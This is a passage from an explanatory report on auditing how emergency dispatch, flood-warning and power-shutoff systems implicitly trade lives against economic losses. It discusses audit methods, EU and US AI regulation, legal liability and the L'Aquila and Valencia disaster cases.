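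Indigenous households ranked well above others with similar characteristics, but they also gained much more consumption from the money. Once the model accounted for this larger gain, the programme appeared to give them about 17% less weight than other households (interval roughly 4% to 23% less). A test rejected equal weights for all households, since the ranking also favoured poorer, larger and less educated families. The weight on children's sick days was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

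Björkegren and colleagues' finding that larger benefits explain most of the priority for indigenous households is fairly solid, but their finding that the programme slightly disfavoured these households is not. The weight became slightly positive when they measured consumption in pesos rather than on a logarithmic scale, and it also became positive when they used only the list of who qualified, without the full ranking.

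The method needs at least one characteristic that affects how much people gain but not how much weight they get in the programme. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. For a rescue service, travel time might work, because it changes how many people a team can save but should not change what their lives are worth. The method also treats any outcome that the researchers leave out as having no value or no effect. It recovers the values that fit the decisions, which may differ from what officials intended if they misjudged who would benefit.

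PROGRESA's ranking did not involve deaths, so the study gives no value per life. In principle, a flood agency could replace health and consumption with expected deaths and damage. Measuring the benefits is harder, because no agency can withhold rescue at random. An auditor would have to look for chance differences in timing, such as which station happened to have a free boat.

In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the three researchers call it a "value audit" and note that outside groups can run one without policymakers' permission, although those groups still need the data.

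### What California's shutoff reports reveal

The reports that California's power companies file on their preventive shutoffs make an outside audit look feasible. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports* (2025), by Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania, models the decisions in reports by PG&E and SDG&E from 2021 to 2024. Each record covers one circuit, a local section of the grid, on one day, and shows whether the company cut the power or warned customers and then cancelled the shutoff.

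The model is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates shutoffs from cancellations. Its inputs are forecasts of wind, humidity, vegetation dryness and fire behaviour. It correctly predicted 92.5% of PG&E's decisions on records held back for testing, but only 11.4% of records were cancellations, so always predicting a shutoff would have scored about 89%. It correctly identified half of the cancellations. A version adjusted to resemble SDG&E's conditions correctly identified 84% of them, but about two thirds of the cancellations it predicted were actually shutoffs.

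Vegetation dryness mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 88.7% in a related test, while removing PG&E's own risk scores made no difference. PG&E may still have used those scores, because they draw on much the same weather data as the other inputs.

The study can therefore help explain when PG&E cuts the power, but not what it thinks a life is worth. Dividing the weight on wind by the weight on humidity gives a rate at which PG&E trades wind against humidity. Calculating a value per life would require estimates, for each circuit, of the deaths and damage a fire would cause and the harm from the outage. The records include only yes-or-no entries for whether PG&E's composite score showed a risk and a benefit from the shutoff.

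Khan and colleagues also sorted the records into four groups by fire risk. In three groups, totaling 381 records, every shutoff went ahead. In the remaining group of 152, only about a fifth did, so that group should be the most informative about PG&E's threshold. One of the three groups, with 85 shutoffs, had an estimated chance of ignition about as low as the mixed group's. Khan and colleagues suggest that these shutoffs went ahead for reasons missing from the model, such as fragile equipment or poor access for emergency crews. A combined measure of ignition and fire severity was also higher for those 85, which may partly explain the decisions.

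### How an audit can mislead

Bad forecasts of deaths can look like a low value per life, because underestimating deaths by half has the same effect as halving the weight on them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* describes the same problem in research on unequal treatment, where many combinations of mistaken beliefs and preferences produce identical decisions. An analyst can check for this by calculating the rate twice, once with the forecasts the system had and once with the best later estimates. If the rate is $20 million with the original forecasts and $10 million with the later estimates, the agency needs better forecasts more than a new rate.

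Errors in a system's risk estimates can be large. *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shut-off Cost Savings* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2024) examines a widely used US index of fire danger near San Bernardino, California, in 2015. The index was at times unusually high in March and May, when no wildfires occurred in that region. During Southern California's largest fire of the year, it was at one point lower than on more than 90% of days. A company that relied on the index could therefore appear to take too much risk in June and too little in March.

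Later estimates have gaps too, because nobody can observe how many people would have died in a town that evacuated. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, faced the same problem with New York judges, because a defendant can miss a court date only if the judge released them. Without further assumptions, some set of preferences can explain any pattern of decisions. Rambachan assumed that certain facts about a defendant affected only the judge's prediction, and used the nearly random assignment of judges to bound the missing outcomes. On those assumptions, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. An auditor of flood warnings could treat the age of a river gauge as such a fact, because it affects the forecast but not the value of the lives downstream.

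Staff can also override the system, so a value per life estimated from final actions alone reflects both the system's recommendations and staff decisions. To separate them, the auditor can fit the choice model once to the recommendations and once to the final actions. If the recommendations implied $20 million per life and the final actions implied $40 million, that would mean dispatchers were correcting a system they thought undervalued lives, or that they had information it lacked.

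A shortage of response teams can make a system appear to value lives less than it does. Suppose a team spends one hour preventing $5 million of damage instead of four hours saving one person. This choice seems to imply a value of at most $5 million per life. But if three similar jobs were waiting, the team could prevent $20 million of damage in those four hours, so the choice implies only that the value is at most $20 million. The auditor should compare only options that were open at the time, count the hours each would take, and check whether the implied value changes on quiet days.

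A crude method for choosing which power lines to switch off can also make the implied value per life misleading. On a model of California's grid, Piansky and colleagues found that using optimisation to choose the lines cut the loss of power by about 80% compared with switching off every line above a risk threshold, at the same fire risk. Someone who studied only the threshold method might conclude that its operators cared little about outages, when in fact they lacked a better way to choose lines. Running the optimisation on the same data would reveal the mistake.

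Legal liability and political pressure distort the ratio if the model omits them. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992), a study of 245 EPA decisions, comments from growers' organisations made a ban less likely and comments from environmental groups made one more likely. With these comments in the model, the implied value of avoiding a cancer case among people who apply pesticides was $35 million. For a power company, an auditor can separate the company's own losses from other people's. If the coefficients are 0.8 per death, 0.04 per $1 million lost by the company and 0.002 per $1 million lost by its customers, the same decisions imply $20 million per life in the company's money and $400 million in its customers'. A change in liability law during the period gives a further test.

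Disasters are rare, so a log with 10,000 calls may cover only three floods. Before trusting a result, the auditor can simulate logs of the same size from a system with a known value per life, say $20 million, and run the whole audit on each. If the estimates range from $5 million to $200 million, the real log can't give a reliable estimate either, and the auditor's time would be better spent on test cases.

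Finally, an audit can correctly measure an implied value per life that nobody chose. Piansky and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of all risk values, a common statistical convention that suited their comparison of methods. A company that copied this rule and recalculated the threshold each year would flag about 5% of cases, however dangerous the year was. A copied threshold still determines who gets help, but it is poor evidence of what officials believe a life is worth. To detect copying, an auditor can check the change history, the vendor's default settings, and whether the threshold changed when the costs did.

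### Testing whether the rate differs between districts

To compare two districts, an auditor can fit the choice model to each and compare the ratios, not the coefficients on deaths. Suppose these are the results:

| District | Per expected death | Per $1 million | Value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.04 | $20 million |
| South | 0.4 | 0.02 | $20 million |
| East | 0.8 | 0.08 | $10 million |

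The south's coefficients on deaths and damage are both half the north's, so both regions trade deaths against damage at the same rate. Decisions in the south are less predictable, perhaps because the data are worse. In the east, a death counts for half as much damage as in the north. Bootstrapping the difference between the east's and the north's ratios of the death coefficient to the damage coefficient shows whether it could be due to chance. An auditor who compares 20 districts with the north should expect about one to look different at the usual 5% level even if all the rates are equal.

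A system can trade lives against dollars at the same rate in two districts and still favour one of them. Multiplying every score in one district, as FEMA's index does with its vulnerability factor, scales lives and dollars equally, but gives that district an advantage when both need the same team. To detect this, the auditor needs cases in which one team could have gone to either district, and should estimate a separate coefficient on deaths for each. If the auditor can query the system, it is quicker to submit the same case with two different addresses.

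Splitting the data widens the intervals. When Van Houtven and Cropper separated workers from other people, the value per cancer case came to $71 million for workers (interval $13 million to $129 million) and $34 million for everyone else ($7 million to $62 million). The intervals were this wide partly because products that endangered many workers also tended to endanger many other people. Because the intervals overlap, EPA may have valued the two groups equally.

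### Records that make an audit possible

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every case considered, including those that got no warning or help | Find both an upper and a lower limit on the rate |
| Forecasts of deaths and damage as they stood at the time | Separate bad forecasts from a low value on life |
| Teams available, travel times and the cost of acting | Separate shortages from preferences |
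| The system's recommendation, the final action and the reason for any change | Separate the software from its operators |
| The code version, weights and thresholds in force, with the source of each | Rerun old cases and find copied numbers |
| What happened afterwards | Check the forecasts |

The shutoff reports lack such records. SDG&E reported only the shutoffs it carried out, so the reports can't be used to tell how much danger it was willing to accept to keep the power on. PG&E's cancellations cover only days when it had already warned customers, not days when it decided against a shutoff before warning them. The entries from PG&E's composite score were missing for the largest group, 293 shutoffs with a high estimated chance of ignition.

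An agency should also save the full ranking of cases, including those it didn't choose. The cases that narrowly missed out are the most useful for estimating the implied value per life, and a list of only the ten streets that got pumps doesn't show how close the eleventh came.

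## Who can challenge the priority, and by what route

Residents can learn from an audit that their county's system values a life at $20 million, but the audit doesn't force the county to change that figure. To change it, residents need contestability, the practical ability to learn of a rule, dispute it and get it changed.

People usually dispute an official decision by appealing it, but that does not work while a flood is rising. If 120 callers were waiting and all of them appealed, fair reviews of ten minutes each would take 20 hours of staff time. An appeal that succeeds the next day is too late for a caller who has drowned. Moving one caller up the queue also moves others down, and they would deserve a hearing too.

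During a flood, a caller can still correct a fact, for instance by ringing back to report that the water has reached the bedroom, and a good system will re-rank the call at once. The correction doesn't change the rule for ranking calls, which people have to challenge before the flood. Anyone who objects to a particular decision has to wait until afterwards.

### EU law on dispatch and triage

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to assess emergency calls, dispatch first responders, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. Developers must manage risks, document the design, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Users must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

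Before a public body first uses a high-risk AI system, the European Commission's *Article 27* requires it to describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and how they can complain. The body must then send the results to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. A fire service that did this honestly would have to consider who waits longest under its ranking, but the article does not require it to state a value per life.

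Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone whom a decision significantly harms also has a right to ask the user of the system to explain what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A court might count the rate at which the system trades deaths against damage as a main element, but the text does not settle this. It also does not say whether the right passes to the family of someone who died. The article gives nobody a right to a different decision or to compensation.

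Anyone can complain to the enforcing authority, including a campaign group that the system has never affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not have to give the complainant a remedy. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking many of the duties. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, which run most dispatch centres. The EU's list of finable breaches omits the duty to assess the effect on people's rights, so a penalty for skipping the assessment would have to come from national law.

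Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city that installs a dispatch system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change it could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The amendment did not postpone the article on explanations, but that article depends on a classification that starts only in December 2027, so a request for an explanation before then might fail.

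### Whether the EU rules cover public warnings

The Act does not mention flood sirens or phone alerts. The closest guidance is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which treats a forecasting system as high-risk only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send first responders. The table applies the draft's examples to hazard alerting and triage systems.

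| What the system does | Status under the draft | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | High-risk | Yes |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk | Yes |
| Helps a commander decide where to place crews before a flood | Exempt, if people evaluate and confirm the priorities | No |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns | High-risk, as critical infrastructure | No |
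| Identifies flood-prone areas or monitors the weather | Not high-risk | No |
| Warns the public directly | Not mentioned, probably not high-risk | Probably not |

The last row is an inference. A system that issues evacuation alerts does not send anyone to help residents, so it seems to fall outside the wording. Google's automatic earthquake alerts probably do too. Under the draft, however, organisations that carry out evacuations may count as first responders. Software that sends buses to a street could therefore be high-risk even though software that alerts its residents to leave is not, and both depend on a threshold that trades lives against economic losses.

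The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the grid example in the table, and software for preventive power shutoffs might well resemble it. But the Act excludes critical infrastructure from both the right to an explanation and the assessment of people's rights, so it would give a household with someone on a ventilator no right to learn why its power went off.

These boundaries could still change. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even a broader reading would not settle whether lives take priority over property, because the draft explains the high-risk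 label by citing danger to people's "life and health" and to "their property" without ranking them.

### US federal rules on high-impact AI

In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum safeguards when federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect human health or public safety, among other things.

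JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that the safeguards include testing before use, monitoring and human oversight, and that agencies had 365 days to document their compliance. Under the memo, agencies are to offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard.

Unlike the EU's wording, this definition could cover public warnings. If the National Weather Service issued flood warnings mainly on the output of an AI model, the model would seem to meet the definition. If forecasters weighed that output against radar and river gauges, the agency could argue that it was not a principal basis for the warnings. The memo does not apply to counties, power companies or Google, which make many of the decisions described so far.

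The new memo probably gives residents nothing to enforce in court. The memo it replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), stated that it created no rights for the public, and the new one is also an instruction to agencies. A resident would need to sue under another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The resident would have to challenge a final decision and prove that it harms them, which is difficult for someone who merely lives near a river.

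### Registers and hearings

People cannot dispute a system they have never heard of, as callers in Seattle found. US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and British central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex 8* lists what a public body must enter there, including its contact details and a summary of its rights assessment, but the list has no field for weights or thresholds. A resident could learn that a dispatch system exists and whom to ask about it, but not how many dollars of damage it treats as equal to a death.

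Asking for the weights may not help if the vendor treats them as a trade secret. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to withhold commercial information that a company normally keeps private.

Regulatory hearings give outsiders more power. In the dispute over the figure of $100 million per life, California's consumer groups could demand data from power companies, and the regulator had to answer their arguments in a published decision. The state also makes the companies pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a case. Without that money, few residents could afford to spend years on a risk formula. Most flood thresholds have no comparable hearing, because an agency can usually set them as internal guidance.

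### What Marylanders chose

An agency can also ask the public before it writes a rule. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, by Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues (2018), describes 15 half-day forums across Maryland in which 324 people discussed who should get a ventilator if a flu pandemic caused a shortage. Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster workers. Small groups considered six principles, including saving those most likely to survive the illness, saving those likely to live longest afterwards, first come first served, and a lottery.

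Participants preferred to prioritize people with the best chances of surviving in the short and long term, but did not want survival to be the only consideration. They disagreed most with expert guidance about withholding a ventilator versus taking one away from a patient who is already using it, which experts have often treated as morally equivalent. A dispatch system raises a similar question whenever it redirects a boat that is already on its way to somebody.

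The forums show that ordinary people can discuss triage in detail, and that experts cannot assume they know what the public thinks. Participants did not compare lives with money, though. A county could run the same exercise with the three rescue sites described earlier and ask residents whether $60 million of damage outweighs two expected deaths. Their answer would only be advice, but a council that ignored it would at least have to explain why. People who volunteer for half a day of discussion may also differ from their neighbours.

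### Inquiries and negligence claims

After a disaster, a public inquiry can often find out more than anyone could learn beforehand, because it can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined a fire in London that killed 72 people in 2017. Its first report found that between 1.30 and 1.50 in the morning, commanders should have dropped the standard advice to stay inside the flats. The fire service dropped it at about 2.35. The bereaved could take part and suggest questions through their lawyers, but only a government minister can set up such an inquiry. British law also forbids the inquiry to rule on liability, and ministers can ignore its recommendations.

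Negligence claims can bring compensation, but courts avoid second-guessing priorities. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted a call for a woman with asthma and took about 40 minutes to arrive. She stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The court stressed that an ambulance had been available, and suggested that a case about competing demands or scarce resources might have ended differently. A family would therefore have a better claim if a dispatcher lost their address than if a triage formula ranked them below a warehouse.

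Many US states take a similar approach. Emergency services owe their duty to the public in general, so an individual usually needs to show a special relationship, such as a promise of help on which the caller relied. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), New York's highest court upheld $800,000 in damages for the family of Amalia DeLong. A dispatcher had told her that help was coming right away, then sent officers to the wrong address, and an intruder killed her.

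### Immunity for discretionary decisions

People can sue the US government for negligence only because the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows it, and the act excludes "discretionary functions". In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court reduced this exclusion to two questions:

1. Did the official have a choice, or did a law or rule prescribe what to do?
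2. If there was a choice, was it of a kind that can involve weighing social, economic or political aims?

A claim against the US government fails if the official was making a policy choice, even a bad one. Setting an alert threshold very likely counts, because it means weighing deaths against the cost of acting. In *Brown v. United States*, the families of lobstermen who drowned in a 1980 storm sued over a forecast of mild weather, which the National Weather Service had issued without repairing a faulty wind sensor on a buoy. The trial judge awarded $1.25 million, but an appeals court reversed that in 1986 because it was up to the government to decide how much to spend on forecasting.

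A 1928 law also bars claims against the federal government for flood damage. In 1954 an appeals court applied it to Kansas City businesses that said officials had wrongly told them the river would not flood them. Counties and states have their own rules, many of them similar.

There is a good reason for this immunity. Juries that could reset a threshold after each disaster would see the people who died, but not the many towns that the same threshold had spared a needless evacuation. But the first question gives agencies a reason to be vague. Suppose a binding rule requires a warning at 10%, and an officer issues none at 30%. The immunity does not apply, because the officer had no choice to make. It would apply if the agency had only told staff to use their judgment. An agency's lawyers may therefore advise against the written specification that would let residents check the rule.

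A legislature could reverse this incentive by protecting agencies from lawsuits if they publish a threshold and follow it in good faith, while leaving agencies that publish none open to claims. Residents would lose some lawsuits, but they could challenge the published threshold before a disaster.

### The L'Aquila prosecutions

Italy's Major Risks Commission met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors and six days before the earthquake struck. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

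Prosecutors argued that the commission had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who would otherwise have slept outside after that night's tremors, as many families traditionally did. They did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court cleared the six in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both rulings a year later. In 2016 a court acquitted De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, in a separate trial.

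The final result is easier to defend than the first verdict. The forecast risk on the evening before the earthquake did not justify an evacuation, according to the cost-loss calculation described earlier. But a family used to sleeping in the car might put the cost of a night outside at €20 per person. If a life is valued at €1 million, as in that calculation, a night outside is worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 50,000, while an evacuation is worthwhile only at 1 in 2,000. So even when the risk is too small to justify an evacuation, it can be large enough that officials should not talk people out of their own precautions.

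A court may reduce compensation for residents who stayed in place, even if they received no alert. In 2022 a civil court in L'Aquila cut compensation for deaths in one collapsed building by 30% because it found that the victims had been careless to stay indoors after the tremors.

### The Valencia investigation

Floods struck the Valencia region of Spain on 29 October 2024 and killed 231 people, according to *La jueza de la dana cierra el curso judicial* (Marco, 2026). The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 8.11 pm, after water had overrun many towns. An investigating judge is examining whether officials committed negligent homicide. The main suspects are Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso.

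RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge found "clear indications" that the two could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026) adds that the judge called those deaths evident proof of negligence and ordered new evidence. These are findings in an investigation, and no court has convicted anyone.

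Carlos Mazón, who was regional president during the flood, still sits in the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. Two years after the flood, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes him as having joined the case as a kind of "potential suspect". The judge has held that Mazón's own defence incriminates Pradas (Diari La Veu, *DANA*, 2026).

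Spanish law lets victims' families join a criminal case as prosecutors, see the evidence and claim compensation within it. Families have learned things this way that they would not have found in any register. València's mayor, María José Catalá, testified that nobody had told her that officials were preparing the alert, and she handed over her phone messages (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de València, a la jueza de la dana*).

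An earlier alert would have cost little. Suppose it had disrupted two million people for an hour each, at €15 an hour, for a loss of €30 million, and would have saved 100 lives in a flood like this one. At €10 million per life, it was worth sending if the chance of such a flood was at least 3%. This doesn't show that the officials put a low value on life, because they may have misread the danger or been confused about who should act. A court can convict for such failures without deciding how much disruption a life is worth.

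### Whether liability produces too many warnings or too few

The best threshold for ordering an evacuation depends on which losses the agency has to pay for. In the town used to explain the cost-loss rule, a $50 million evacuation would prevent $284 million in losses, so the best threshold is an 18% chance of the hazard. But the agency might pay only $5 million of the evacuation's cost, for buses and overtime, while businesses and residents bear the rest.

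| What the agency has to pay | Threshold that minimises its own costs |
|---|---|
| Its own $5 million, and all losses from a missed flood | 1.8% |
| Its own $5 million only | It never evacuates |
| The full cost of evacuating, and all losses from a missed flood | 18% |

If the agency is liable only for misses, it warns far too often, much as fear of fire claims can make a power company too quick to cut the power. If it is fully immune, its only reasons to warn are conscience and pressure from voters. Making it pay for the losses caused by both its misses and its warnings would in theory restore the right threshold, but courts would struggle to calculate the losses of every closed shop, and a town might go bankrupt after one flood.

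Real cases give mixed evidence on whether fear of legal liability leads officials to issue false alarms. In January 2013, three months after the first L'Aquila verdict, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany warned of a possible earthquake, and thousands of people spent the night outside, but no earthquake came. Fear of prosecution may have played a part, though one night is weak evidence and the precaution was reasonable if the risk was high enough. US federal forecasters have little to fear from lawsuits and still issue many false alarms, so their sense of duty or fear of public blame must matter more.

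Liability may affect what officials say more than when they warn. De Bernardinis and the dispatcher in the DeLong case both gave an assurance that turned out to be false. A cautious lawyer would tell officials to promise nothing and give no opinion on whether people are safe, even when a frank estimate would help residents decide for themselves.

### Whether to publish the rate

Agencies have three main reasons for keeping their rates and thresholds private. One is that people might game the system. If callers learn that the words "not breathing" bring an ambulance first, some will say them when they aren't true. But most people can guess that already, and knowing that a system counts a death as $13.7 million would not help anyone get help sooner. A town might exaggerate its population or property values to rank higher, but an agency can check those figures against tax records. It makes sense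 to publish the weights and keep secret only the methods for catching false claims.

The risk of panic is a weaker reason for keeping a threshold secret. Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s found that people rarely flee in panic and more often underreact. Publishing a threshold in a council document months before a flood is also less likely to cause panic than sounding a siren.

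The third reason is that officials who state a number get punished for it, and there is evidence that they are right to worry. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital manager choosing between a $1 million transplant for a child and other hospital needs. People thought worse of the manager if he deliberated at length, even when he then paid for the transplant. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about companies that had weighed safety costs against lives. The jurors tended to punish companies for having done the analysis, and awarded more damages against one that had used a higher value per life, perhaps because they took the larger number as a starting point.

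A company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to calculate how it trades lives against economic losses. Federal agencies have less excuse, since the Federal Tort Claims Act rules out juries and punitive damages. But elected officials still face voters, who may react much as Tetlock's participants did. That could lead an agency to replace an explicit rate with an unexamined one, which would shield officials from criticism but leave the public no safer from flooding.

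Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer, because outsiders cannot point them out. An agency that fears the reaction to a number on its own can publish the full written specification described earlier, with an example of a decision that the number would change. Some residents will still be angry that their county has put a price on life, but they will be able to argue for a different price before the next flood.
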